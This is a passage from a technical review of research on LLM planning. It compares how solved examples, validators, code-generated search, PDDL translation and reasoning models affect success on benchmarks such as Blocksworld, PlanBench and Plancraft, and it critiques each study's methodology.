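The collapse with two examples of another type may have a simpler cause than a failure to generalise. The ReAct prompt has only a one-line instruction before the examples, so the examples may be the model's only source for the game's commands. If neither example heats anything, the model may not know how to word the heating command. In that case the examples served as a domain description, and a prompt that listed the commands might have prevented much of the loss.

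Two smaller tests are less open to this objection. In one, GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and had to put two there, which takes the same commands twice. Its success rate fell from 52% with examples of the right type to 9%. In the other, it saw examples of heating an object, which include moving the object, and then had to move an object without heating it. Its success rate fell from 18% to 0%. The model had apparently seen every command it needed, so these results are the clearest signs of imitation in the study.

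Verma and colleagues also rewrote the reasoning in the examples. When they replaced it with an instruction to take a deep breath and work step by step, the GPT-3.5 models' scores changed little, GPT-4's rose from 23.3% to 36.6%, and Claude's fell from 56.6% to 30.0%. In the tower problems, by contrast, the reasoning accounted for most of the gain. Perhaps the household examples needed less explanation because their actions and the game's replies already show the whole procedure of finding the object, taking it and carrying it to the right place.

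Every prompt contained at least one example, so the study did not test models given only a list of commands. Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, extended the study to the WebShop shopping tasks and to more models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B. They again concluded that success depends mainly on how similar the examples are to the test task.

### A search procedure written into the prompt

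If models can follow a procedure from examples, the examples could demonstrate a search, as they do in Algorithm of Thoughts, the single-prompt alternative to tree of thoughts. In *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them*, Sel, Jia and Jin (2025) found that models using this method often lost track of the state. In Blocksworld, for example, a model would propose an action for an arrangement of blocks that no longer existed.

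The example searches in their new version, Algorithm-of-Thoughts+, restate the current state every few actions in a short line such as "A on table, D on C on table, B on table". The model can then read the latest state instead of working it out from the whole history.

The other change replaces human intuitions about where to search with random exploration. A program takes one successful attempt and four failed ones, jumps between them for a random number of steps, and finishes with the last steps of the successful attempt. This makes examples easier to produce because nobody has to write down why a step looks promising.

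The main planning tests used Blocksworld and Logistics. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved:

| Domain | Examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Chain of thought | 35 | 34 | 43 | 25 |
| | Algorithm of Thoughts | 45 | 43 | 66 | 35 |
| | With random searches | 44 | 44 | 67 | 35 |
| | With restated states | 84 | 73 | 84 | 80 |
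| | With both (Algorithm-of-Thoughts+) | 82 | 73 | 82 | 77 |
| Logistics | Chain of thought | 14 | 16 | 27 | 5 |
| | Algorithm of Thoughts | 24 | 34 | 41 | 32 |
| | With random searches | 24 | 35 | 41 | 36 |
| | With restated states | 80 | 72 | 51 | 77 |
| | With both (Algorithm-of-Thoughts+) | 80 | 70 | 53 | 75 |

Restating the state produced almost the whole gain. The random searches neither helped nor hurt, so the examples didn't need to show well-chosen searches. The method also needed a capable model, since Llama 3.1 8B solved only 5% of the Blocksworld problems and 14% of the Logistics problems with it. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 used about 2,100 tokens per problem with the method, compared with 650 for chain of thought and tens of thousands for tree searches on similar problems.

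Sel and colleagues also ran Tree-Planner, which samples 25 plans and merges them into a tree. It solved 44% of the Blocksworld problems with GPT-4, but one of the solved examples in its prompt had the plan for a different problem, and that plan starts with an illegal action.

Sel and colleagues accurately describe these results as planning without outside tools, but the model did have solved examples from the test domain. The Blocksworld prompt contains the rules and six solved problems with four blocks each, and the Logistics prompt contains solved Logistics problems. The chain-of-thought prompts had solved examples too, so the table shows how much the way an example is written matters, but not how a model would do without one.

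In five of the six Blocksworld examples, the solution puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up, which is the universal algorithm again. Only two of the six include backtracking, each time after a single illegal action. The examples also contain comments explaining the choice of steps, although the method is supposed to work without them. A model that imitated these examples would mostly be following a shortcut that makes search unnecessary in Blocksworld. The shortcut has no obvious equivalent in Logistics, so the gains there are better evidence that restating the state helps in general.

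The progression proof also included the state after every action, yet GPT-4 solved only 6.9% of the tower problems with it. Some of the difference is probably due to problem size, because the towers had up to 20 blocks and PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five. The progression proof also had much longer descriptions of each state and didn't include a general way to solve the problem.

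### Taking the examples away

The simplest way to measure what examples contribute is to remove them and change nothing else. *Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) does this with tasks based on crafting in the computer game Minecraft. The agent has an inventory of items and a goal, such as making a green bed. It can smelt items in a furnace or move them into a 3 × 3 grid, where the right arrangement produces a new item. It sees the result of each action and has at most 30 steps. Some tasks are impossible, and the agent can stop by saying so.

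Llama 3.3 70B received written rules, the format for each action and a search tool that returned the correct recipe for any item. In one condition, the prompt also contained two short solved examples, one for making andesite (a kind of stone) and one for smelting iron. The figures are averages over five runs:

| Measure | Two examples | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all solvable tasks | 0.65 | 0.53 |
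| Success, easy tasks | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Success, medium tasks | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Success, hard tasks | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Recipe searches per task | 2.42 | 1.63 |
| Extra actions compared with a handwritten planner | 3.96 | 4.98 |

Removing the examples lowered the model's success rate by 12 percentage points, to about four fifths of what it had been. The drop was largest on the medium tasks and small on the hard ones, where the model usually failed even with the examples.

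The two examples were too simple to be near-copies of most test tasks, which could need several recipes in a row. They may have helped by showing a routine of looking up the recipe, thinking about it, then acting. Without them, the model searched for a third fewer recipes and was worse at identifying impossible tasks. Adding a sentence to the instructions that recommended a search before each new item might have recovered some of the loss, but Dagan and colleagues did not test this.

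The recipes mattered more than the examples. With examples but no search tool, the same model solved 26% of the tasks, and adding the tool raised this to 67%. Recipes are a large part of Minecraft's rules, so an accurate description of the domain helped about three times as much as the two solved problems. However, the agent got feedback after each action, and a model that has to write a whole plan in advance may depend more on examples.

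Feedback can also make up for missing examples. *Towards Zero-Knowledge Task Planning via a Language-based Approach* (Merz Hoffmeister, Scassellati and Rakita, 2026) tested a GPT-4o planner on four simulated household tasks. Given error messages as feedback but no examples, the planner succeeded in 177 of 200 trials, compared with 96 for a planner given solved examples but no such feedback.

### Teaching or imitation?

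Stechly and colleagues also tested GPT-4-Turbo on simpler puzzles that they could make longer at will. One describes a coin that some people flip and others don't, and asks whether it is still heads up. Another asks for the last letters of a list of words, joined together. The table shows the percentage correct:

| Prompt | Coin flips | Last letters |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 56.4 | 10.0 |
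| "Let's think step by step" | 95.7 | 52.5 |
| Worked examples | 98.9 | 51.1 |
| Worked examples with incorrect reasoning | 96.8 | 48.2 |

Here the examples added little to what the model could do when told to reason, and those with faulty reasoning worked almost as well as correct ones. The examples helped mainly by making the model write out steps. In Blocksworld, however, GPT-4 solved 5.0% of the tower problems when told to think step by step and more than 50% when shown a procedure. Examples can therefore teach a procedure that a model doesn't use without them, at least for short problems of a familiar kind.

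In the coin puzzle, a model also generalized well beyond its examples. Its accuracy was perfect with one to four people and stayed above 90% until the puzzles had about 31 people. In the letter puzzle, answers for long lists tended to have the right letters in the wrong order or number, as if the model had learned what an answer should look like better than how to produce it.

A third puzzle, simplifying bracketed sums, bears on whether accumulated small errors explain the failures on longer problems. Every model Stechly and colleagues tried correctly solved all 118 sums with two single-digit numbers and a single-digit result, but accuracy still collapsed on long expressions. The researchers attribute this to a failure to learn the procedure rather than to accumulated error. But they tested the sums one at a time. In a long expression, the model also has to find the innermost bracket and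 copy the rest correctly, and errors in those steps can accumulate too.

The best evidence of imitation comes from training, which uses many more examples. Dagan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 1,145 solved crafting tasks, which raised its success rate from 4% to 40%. When they gave it the search tool, which the training examples had not used, it almost never searched and still solved about 41%. The untrained version did use the tool, and its success rate rose from 6% to 22%.

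A user who has only the rules is at a disadvantage under both views, because the model lacks a procedure if examples teach one, and lacks anything to copy if examples invite imitation. A user can write a procedure down once for the whole domain, but would need a new example for each kind of problem if the model only imitates. Bohnet and colleagues' results favour written instructions for checking plans, because a three-step procedure was as effective without worked examples as with them. None of the studies here tested whether a model can write plans when given the universal algorithm in words and no solved problem.

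The size of the effect also depends on the model. The tower and household experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, and the Algorithm-of-Thoughts+ tests used models up to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, none of which are reasoning models. The one reasoning model in Plancraft, Qwen3 30B, solved 27% of the tasks without the search or thinking tools, compared with 18% for Llama 3.3 70B, but its prompt always included the two examples. Frontier models have since solved much larger planning problems with examples only from other domains, so the dependence on same-domain examples in these experiments is more typical of models from 2023 and 2024 than of current ones.

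## What changes when a program checks or finds the plan?

In the experiments so far, language models did badly at jobs that ordinary programs do without error, such as tracking the state, checking preconditions and trying every alternative. Solved examples made up for some of this. Researchers have also handed the jobs to programs, and have divided the work in three ways:

- The model writes a plan, and a validator returns errors until a plan passes.
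- The model writes code for the legal moves and the goal test, and an ordinary search program runs the code.
- The model translates the problem into PDDL, and a classical planner finds the plan.

A planning method is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. In *Thought of Search*, a 2024 paper from IBM, Katz, Kokel and colleagues examined tree of thoughts, RAP and eight other ways of planning with a language model, and found that none of them is sound or complete. The model may write an illegal step, and the searches keep too few branches to guarantee finding a solution.

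### Sending plans back with errors

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that language models are useful for guessing plans but can't be trusted to check them. Their framework, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

1. The model reads the problem and writes a candidate plan.
2. If a checker needs the plan in a special notation, the model rewrites it.
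3. A set of "critics" tests the plan. Hard critics test correctness, and for a PDDL problem the critic can be VAL. Soft critics judge style or the user's preferences, and may themselves be language models.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the program returns it.
5. Otherwise a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.

The program's feedback can be as brief as "try again", or it can list every error or suggest a repair. People help write the domain description once and clarify each problem once, but they take no part in the feedback loop. A person who keeps prompting until the plan looks right may be steering the model to the answer without noticing.

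With VAL as the critic, the loop solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds, compared with about 35% for a single attempt by GPT-4. It solved 70% of Logistics problems but only about 10% of problems in Mystery Blocksworld, the version with misleading names.

If every attempt had an independent one-in-three chance, 15 attempts would solve 99.8% of the problems. The loop leveled off at 82%, so the model must have kept failing on some problems despite VAL's feedback. A validator can reject a bad plan, but the model still has to come up with a good one. In Mystery Blocksworld, GPT-4 on its own solved 26 of 600 problems with a solved example in the prompt and 1 of 600 without.

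The method also improves results where no PDDL exists. On TravelPlanner, the best earlier prompting method with GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 0.7% of the requests. Kambhampati and colleagues turned the benchmark's constraints, such as the budget, into critics and report solving about six times as many after at most ten rounds, though that is still only around 4%, with a weak model. The language model wrote the code for many of the critics.

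Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a classical planner can need orders of magnitude less computation on a problem it can handle. They argue for the loop because some problems are hard to write down completely for a planner. In planning a space mission, for instance, several specialists may each be able to say only that they have no objection to a plan.

Katz and colleagues object that the loop may never end without a limit on the number of rounds, and that the framework does not explain how to get a reliable validator for a domain that has no formal model. The second objection is only partly fair, because Kambhampati and colleagues propose that an expert write the formal model with a language model's help. But writing it takes a lot of work, which someone has to do before the first plan can be checked.

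### A checker that explains a failure

When a validator sees only finished plans, the model has to work out which early decision caused the failure. *CORE* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a checker during the search. The model proposes one decision at a time, and the checker returns "pass", "unknown" or "fail". With a "fail", it also returns a conflict core, a set of decisions that cannot all appear in any valid solution. The program then goes back to the most recent decision in the core, skipping everything after it, and stores the core so that it never tries that combination again. Programs that solve logic and scheduling puzzles have used both techniques since the 1990s.

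The worked example is the Game of 24 with the numbers 1, 3, 4 and 6. The model starts with 1 + 3 = 4, continues with 4 + 6 = 10 and ends with 4 + 10 = 14. An ordinary search would retry the last step and then the second. The checker finds that 4, 4 and 6 can't make 24, so the core contains only the first step. The search goes straight back to that step, and a different first step leads to 6 ÷ (1 − 3 ÷ 4) = 24.

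To show that, the checker has to try every way of finishing from 4, 4 and 6. This is easy with three numbers left, but a checker that can do it for any position could solve the puzzle without a language model. The method is more attractive when a checker can find conflicts without searching. In graph colouring, for example, two connected points with the same colour conflict whatever the colours of the other points.

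Song and colleagues tested that case with a simple program in place of the language model. On networks of 30 points, the median number of checks fell from 223.5 with ordinary backtracking to 134.5. On networks of 36 points, it fell from 267 to 173.5. Most of the saving came from jumping back, and the stored conflicts added about 8%. On networks of 18 points there was almost no difference, because the search rarely went wrong.

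They then compared CORE with tree of thoughts and self-consistency, using two small open models. These are the success rates on 200 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, and the averages over five benchmarks that also covered maths, Game of 24 and programming:

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B: Blocksworld (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: average (%) | Qwen3 8B: Blocksworld (%) | Qwen3 8B: average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
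| Chain of thought | 41.0 | 55.1 | 50.5 | 69.0 |
| Vote over eight chains | 48.0 | 64.4 | 54.5 | 75.6 |
| Tree of thoughts | 67.0 | 72.5 | 69.5 | 81.8 |
| CORE | 73.0 | 75.9 | 74.5 | 84.2 |

CORE led on every benchmark with both models. It also used fewer tokens and fewer checks than tree of thoughts (10.9 against 18.6 checks per problem with the older model). In Blocksworld its lead was 10 or 12 problems out of 200, small enough to be partly luck.

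Tree of thoughts beat a single chain of thought by 19 to 26 points in Blocksworld, whereas it lost in Liu and colleagues' test. Here it could use a verifier and had no 200-second limit. The result fits the earlier evidence that illegal actions cause many of the failures when a model searches unaided.

Song and colleagues prove that CORE never discards a valid solution and always finds one if it exists, provided that every core is correct, the model eventually proposes every legal step, and no budget cuts the search short. In the experiments, the model proposed four candidates per step and the program stopped after 32 checks, so the guarantee of finding a solution didn't apply. It is also unclear whether every core was correct, and Song and colleagues list auditing the cores as a next step. A correct core requires an early mistake to rule out every way of finishing, which rarely happens in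 Blocksworld because its actions are reversible.

### Code for the legal moves

Thought of Search takes the language model out of the search altogether. It has four steps:

1. A person describes the problem in words and asks the model for a Python function that lists every state reachable in one move.
2. The person asks for a second function that tests whether a state meets the goal.
3. The person reads the code, reports any errors and gets a corrected version.
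4. An ordinary search, breadth-first or depth-first, runs the two functions on every problem in the domain.

Tree of thoughts needs new calls to the model for each new problem, whereas here one set of calls serves the whole domain. Katz and colleagues used GPT-4, repeated the procedure five times for each of four test sets, and solved every solvable problem each time. PrOntoQA, in the table, consists of logic questions about made-up categories.

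| Test set | Problems | Calls, Thought of Search | Calls, tree of thoughts (projected) | Time for all the searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 1,362 | 2.2 | 102,000 | 2–7 seconds |
| Mini crosswords | 20 | 3.8 | 5,000 | 6–346 seconds |
| Blocksworld (4–5 blocks) | 502 | 3.8 | 201,000 | 0.6–10 seconds |
| PrOntoQA | 4,000 | 2.6 | 600,000 | 2–3 seconds |

The call counts for Thought of Search are averages over the five repeats. Katz and colleagues did not run tree of thoughts, so they calculated its calls by multiplying five proposals per state, five states kept per step, the maximum number of steps and the number of problems. For Blocksworld that is 5 × 5 × 16 × 502, or 200,800.

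The formula is too high because most of the Blocksworld problems need far fewer than 16 actions, so a search could stop early. But it also allows too few calls for each Game of 24 puzzle: 75, when the original settings need up to 275 if every rating counts as a call. Using 275 would bring the total to about 375,000. Both corrections are small compared with the gap of four or five orders of magnitude.

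The comparison is less fair for the crosswords. Katz and colleagues gave their program ten possible answers to each clue, always including the right one, while the model in tree of thoughts had to generate the answers itself. Thought of Search therefore leaves out the part of a crossword that a language model is good at, which is finding words that fit a clue.

The planning problems were also small. Even five blocks allow only 866 states, so a blind search finds a shortest plan immediately. For larger problems, the search needs a heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal. A model could also write this heuristic as code.

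### Who checks the code?

The guarantee depends on step 3. *Planning with Language Models Through The Lens of Efficiency* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2024), a shorter version of the paper, includes an exchange with the open model DeepSeek-Coder 33B. The model's first goal test for the Game of 24 checked only whether the first number was 24, so it would have accepted 24 with other numbers left over. The user asked how many numbers a finished puzzle should have, and the model corrected the function.

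Other errors are harder to see. The goal test printed in the longer paper checks whether the last number equals 24 exactly. Computers round fractions, so 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3), the only solution for 3, 3, 8 and 8, comes out as 23.99999999999999 and fails. A program with this test would never return a wrong answer, but it would report a solvable puzzle as unsolvable. The shorter paper's version avoids the problem by allowing a difference of 0.001.

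*Automating Thought of Search*, by Cao, Katz and colleagues, presented at the planning conference ICAPS in 2026, replaces human feedback with automated tests. A program first runs the goal test on states with known answers, such as a lone 24 and the pair 24 and 1 in the Game of 24. It then runs a search on a few sample problems and looks for impossible moves, which in the Game of 24 include any that don't leave exactly one number fewer. Finally, it checks that the move function produces some known legal moves. After any failure, the program gives the model the state that failed and tells it to explain and fix the mistake.

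With GPT-4o, this took an average of 2.0 to 5.8 calls, depending on the domain, about as many as with a human checker. In one set of Blocksworld runs, GPT-4o's code solved 52% of the problems on average before any feedback and 100% after all the tests. Llama 3.1 405B's code went from 0% to 89%.

A typical mistake was to let the hand unstack a block while it already held another. The new block overwrote the old one, which vanished from the state. This produced invalid plans, though only on some problems. Cao and colleagues point out that passing the tests doesn't prove the code correct, so they also validated every solution, using VAL for Blocksworld.

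Neither version's opening prompt includes solved plans. However, Cao and colleagues assume that someone has specified how to write down a state, and their Blocksworld tests include moves from two plans they made up. This requires more than a description of the rules, but much less work than solving hundreds of problems.

### Translating a problem into PDDL

A classical planner already contains a good search and good heuristics, so a model can instead supply the formal description. LLM+P, the system in which Liu and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a planner, relies on a person to write the PDDL file with the domain's rules. The model's share of the work is small:

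1. GPT-4 reads the new problem in English, together with one example of a problem from the same domain and its PDDL version.
2. It writes a PDDL file with the objects, the starting state and the goal.
3. Fast Downward, a classical planner, combines this file with the rules and searches for a plan for up to 200 seconds.
4. GPT-4 translates the plan back into English.

The example shows a translation, not a plan, but it still has to come from the same domain. The table gives the percentage of the 20 problems in each domain for which the system found a correct plan, including plans longer than necessary:

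| Domain | Without the example | With the example |
|---|---|---|
| Barman | 0 | 100 |
| Blocksworld | 0 | 90 |
| Floortile | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | 0 | 100 |
| Storage | 0 | 85 |
| Termes | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | 0 | 90 |

That makes 97 of 140 problems solved with the example, compared with 24 when GPT-4 wrote the plans itself after seeing an example plan. Most failures came from missing facts. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the planner could not get the robots across the floor.

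The column of zeros comes from a test that withheld more than a domain-specific example, so it doesn't prove that a model can't translate a problem without one. In the prompt that Liu and colleagues print, GPT-4 gets the English problem and a request for a PDDL file, but not the file that contains the domain's rules. It had no way of knowing that this domain calls an empty hand `arm-empty`, and it wrote `empty`. A list of the domain's terms might have prevented that error, but GPT-4 also made a real mistake when it forgot to put the bottom block on the table.

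### Writing the rules as well

NL2Plan, from Gestrin and colleagues, asks for neither a rules file nor an example from the domain. The user writes a few sentences, and GPT-4 builds the whole PDDL description in stages:

1. It lists the types of object, such as trucks and packages.
2. It arranges them in a hierarchy, in which trucks and planes are both vehicles, for instance.
3. It names the actions the task needs and describes them in English.
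4. It writes each action in PDDL with its preconditions and effects, inventing the facts it needs along the way. It goes through all the actions twice, so that the second time it can use the full list of facts.
5. It writes the objects, the starting state and the goal.
6. A classical planner searches for a plan or reports that it found none.

After each of the first five stages, a second GPT-4 prompt reviews the result against a checklist. In stages 4 and 5, a program also looks for formal errors, such as undefined facts. The program found errors in 78% of the actions, so this check was important. The GPT-4 reviewer was less reliable, and about a fifth of its advice on actions would have made them worse. The worked examples in the prompts all come from Logistics, not from the test domains.

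They tested the system on 15 tasks, three in each of five settings, and compared it with GPT-4 told to think step by step. One domain, independent set reconfiguration, is a network puzzle in which the planner must move a set of markers to new points without ever having markers on two connected points. In a second version of the puzzle, the user also suggested modelling each move as a removal followed by an addition.

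| Setting | Chain of thought | NL2Plan | NL2Plan's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |
| Tyreworld | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Described a closed car boot as open |
| Household | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Left out necessary facts; referred back to an earlier draft |
| Network puzzle | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Made connections run in one direction only (twice) |
| Network puzzle with a hint | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | None |

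NL2Plan solved 10 tasks. Chain of thought solved 2 and produced two more plans that Gestrin and colleagues considered questionable. Chain of thought mostly failed by breaking the rules, for example by lifting a whole stack of blocks at once. The same model, GPT-4, usually wrote the rules correctly when it did so one action at a time. Gestrin and colleagues suggest that models reason better about an action in isolation than in the middle of a plan.

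The rules were also wrong in two domains. In Tyreworld, lowering the car used up a jack instead of giving one back. In the network puzzle, a marker could never move to a neighbouring point. The easy tasks didn't need either action, so the mistakes showed up only in the harder ones.

The test was small, with fifteen tasks, and the tasks were not independent. Gestrin and colleagues ran the complete system only on the easy task in each setting to save money, then reused its rules for the medium and hard tasks. In Tyreworld and Household, they added the missing types, facts and actions by hand. The full system therefore ran five times and solved the easy task each time. If the version of the puzzle with a hint were left out, the score would be 7 of 12 against 2 of 12.

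GPT-4 had also probably seen PDDL versions of Blocksworld and Tyreworld during training, but not of the network puzzle, where NL2Plan solved one of three tasks without the hint. The test is encouraging for domains that resemble known ones, but its evidence for new domains comes from only a few tasks.

A new domain used about 102,000 tokens on average, compared with 630 for a chain of thought. Writing the actions took 71% of that. Another problem in the same domain uses about 14,000, because the system can keep the rules.

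### Agents that repair the description

*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, first posted in December 2025, describes a more flexible system. A language model turns the user's text into a structured outline, uses the outline to write the rules and the problem in PDDL, and runs a planner. It then reads the planner's and validator's logs and chooses a specialised prompt to repair the files. One prompt fixes syntax, another looks for constraints missing from the PDDL, and a third checks the order of events. The model can also write a new prompt for an unforeseen problem. The system runs for up to four rounds without human intervention.

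Tests of the system on PlanBench used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, both since superseded. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over three runs of 50 problems. Depots combines Logistics with crate stacking, and the last row is for a version of Logistics with misleading names.

| Domain | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with the system | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with the system |
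|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Obfuscated Logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

GPT-5.4 gained between 51 and 93 points, while Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing because its score was already close to the maximum. GPT-5.4 scored 100% in Mystery Blocksworld, where LLM-Modulo reached 10%. A planner treats names as arbitrary labels, so misleading names don't affect its results once the description is correct.

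The grading makes the exact figures doubtful. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, compared each plan in English with a reference plan, and its scores for the same results differed by up to 12 points across three gradings. It might also favor plans that resemble the reference, which a planner that finds shortest plans will often produce. Checking the plans with VAL could have resolved these doubts. Still, the same judge passed about 97% or more of Gemini's unaided plans, so it was not simply rejecting plans that a model wrote without help, and a 12-point variation can't explain a 90-point gap.

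The system helped less on other tasks. It changed GPT-5.4's scores on Natural Plan's trip, meeting and calendar tasks by no more than four points in either direction. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a maze, it sometimes lowered scores. With corridors of 90 to 100 squares, GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash from 76% to 68%. A model that can already solve a problem may do worse when it has to describe the problem formally first.

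The translation itself has improved on Floortile, where LLM+P had solved nothing. The agents solved 43.7% of the domain's problems with GPT-4o and 68.7% with GPT-5-mini, compared with 26% for GPT-5-mini alone.

### What the guarantee covers

A plan that VAL accepts is guaranteed to be valid under the PDDL description VAL was given. The same is true of a plan from a classical planner or from a search over generated code. No program in these systems can prove that the description matches what the user meant.

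If a model wrote the rules of Blocksworld and left `(clear ?x)` out of the preconditions for picking up a block, VAL would accept GPT-4's faulty plan for the two-tower problem. That plan picked up C while D was still on top of it, but broke no other rule. If the model instead added an extra precondition, the planner might report that a solvable problem has no solution.

NL2Plan made both kinds of error. In two of its five failures, the planner found no plan, so the user knew something was wrong. In the other three, the system returned a plan that fitted its own description of the task but failed the actual task. This is an improvement on chain of thought, which gave no warning in any of its failures, but a user who took the planner's involvement as proof that the plan was correct would have been misled three times.

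The risk depends on where the description comes from. In LLM+P an expert writes the rules, so the language model can only get the individual problem wrong. LLM-Modulo assumes that an expert has approved the model behind the critics, and Thought of Search assumes that someone competent has read the code. NL2Plan and the PDDL-writing agents can run without a person checking the rules. Their validators catch undefined facts and bad syntax, but another language model judges whether the rules are true.

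Checking by hand is a fairly small job. Blocksworld has four actions, and a correct description of them can be reused for every later problem in the domain. The starting state and goal change with each problem, so they have to be checked each time.

Sometimes the user's text is ambiguous, and even a careful reader can't tell which description of the problem is right. Natural Plan's trip-planning answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, but GPT-5-mini and GPT-5 counted it only for the city of departure, so they often got a different itinerary. A planner could produce a provably valid trip under either reading.

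## Do reasoning models still need these methods to plan?

GPT-4 needed a program to check or find its plans because it so often wrote invalid ones. Reasoning models make far fewer mistakes, and the best now solve about as many hard planning problems as classical planners do. Voting, tree search and step-by-step scoring therefore have less to add, although reasoning models could still improve a lot on the hardest problems.

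### Search inside one answer

Developers typically train a reasoning model on problems with checkable answers, such as maths questions. The model writes many chains of thought for each problem, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes the chains that ended correctly more probable. On hard problems, chains in which the model tries a step, finds a mistake and starts again reach the right answer more often, so the training favours them and nobody has to specify when to backtrack.

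Companies publish few details about how their reasoning models work, so Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, had to guess how OpenAI's o1 worked. They supposed that reinforcement learning had taught it which chains of thought tend to succeed, much as AlphaGo learned which moves tend to win.

In one long chain of thought, a reasoning model can do several jobs that tree of thoughts gives to separate prompts, such as proposing a step, working out the new state and judging it. The model can also read its failed attempts as it writes, while tree of thoughts usually leaves such attempts out of its rating prompts.

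Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at what such a chain contains. They gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in PDDL, with one solved example. In one problem, 50 blocks stood in six towers and the goal was to put block 3 on block 16. The prompt listed the facts in scrambled order, so the towers were hard to see. According to Google's summary of the reasoning, the model traced seven blocks above block 3, then three above block 16. It planned to move all ten to the table and checked the plan against the starting facts.

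This is a step-by-step procedure with hardly any searching. In successful plans, reasoning tokens grew linearly with the length of the shortest plan, at about 47 tokens per action, so a 16-action plan takes about 750. The tree-of-thoughts searches that Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues ran on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems used 23,000 to 32,000 tokens each, though those totals probably include the prompts.

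Corrêa and colleagues saw something similar in the reasoning of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model. In Blocksworld, it often put every block on the table and then built the goal, a procedure that Stechly and colleagues had to show GPT-4 with solved examples. At least in this domain, the newer model seems to have learned in training what older models needed in the prompt.

### PlanBench from GPT-4 to o1

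The table shows how many problems each model solved in 2024 on two PlanBench sets of 600 problems each: Blocksworld, and Mystery Blocksworld, which uses misleading names. It gives results with and without a solved example from the same domain in the prompt. A dash means the researchers did not run the test.

| Model | Blocksworld, no example | Blocksworld, one example | Mystery, no example | Mystery, one example |
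|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 206 | 1 | 26 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 346 | 0 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 284 | 5 | 21 |
| o1-mini | 340 | – | 115 | – |
| o1-preview | 587 | – | 317 | 247 |

Before o1, no model came close to solving the whole Blocksworld set, and none reached 5% on the Mystery version, which uses misleading names. GPT-4 solved only 10% of the Mystery problems even when the prompt explained how to translate the names back. The early version of o1 solved 98% of the ordinary problems and more than half of the Mystery ones. It did better on the Mystery problems without a solved example than with one, so it did not depend on examples from the same domain.

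o1-preview still had clear limits. When Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the names with random strings, it solved 37% of the problems. It solved 24% of 110 larger problems that had ordinary names and needed plans of 20 to 40 actions, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. Of 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible, returned an empty plan for 19, and wrote a full plan for the other 54. It cost $42 per 100 problems, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. Fast Downward solved every problem in the original set in well under a second each.

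PlanBench is now too easy for the best models, as Gemini 3 Flash's near-perfect scores without a planner showed.

### 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues first posted their comparison in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They used eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, a contest for classical planners, and generated 45 new tasks for each to reduce the chance that a model had seen the answers in training.

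The prompt contained the rules and the task in PDDL, plus the two examples from other domains, Gripper and Logistics. The models had no tools and one attempt per task, and VAL checked the plans. This is therefore the most relevant large test of models that are given a domain's rules but no solved problems from that domain.

The prompt also included a checklist of common pitfalls. It covered the answer format, the allowed action names, the number of parameters each action takes, and the requirements that every action be legal and that the plan reach the goal. It gave no advice on how to find a plan.

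The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest, Scorpion Maidu, had won the competition's track for finding valid plans that need not be the shortest. The table shows the number of tasks solved out of 45 in each domain:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 21 | 34 |
| Childsnack (making and serving sandwiches) | 23 | 38 | 44 |
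| Floortile (painting floor tiles) | 21 | 10 | 25 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 35 | 36 |
| Rovers (collecting samples and images) | 31 | 14 | 16 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 15 |
| Spanner (tightening nuts) | 30 | 45 | 45 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 30 |
| Total out of 360 | 234 | 205 | 245 |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's much higher score mainly to its training for reasoning. That is plausible, although GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 probably differ in other ways too.

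Gemini solved 11 more tasks than the best planner, but that lead could change if the models had a second attempt. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu in four domains and trailed it in the other four. Using the best of the three tested planners for each domain would have solved 253 tasks, more than Gemini did.

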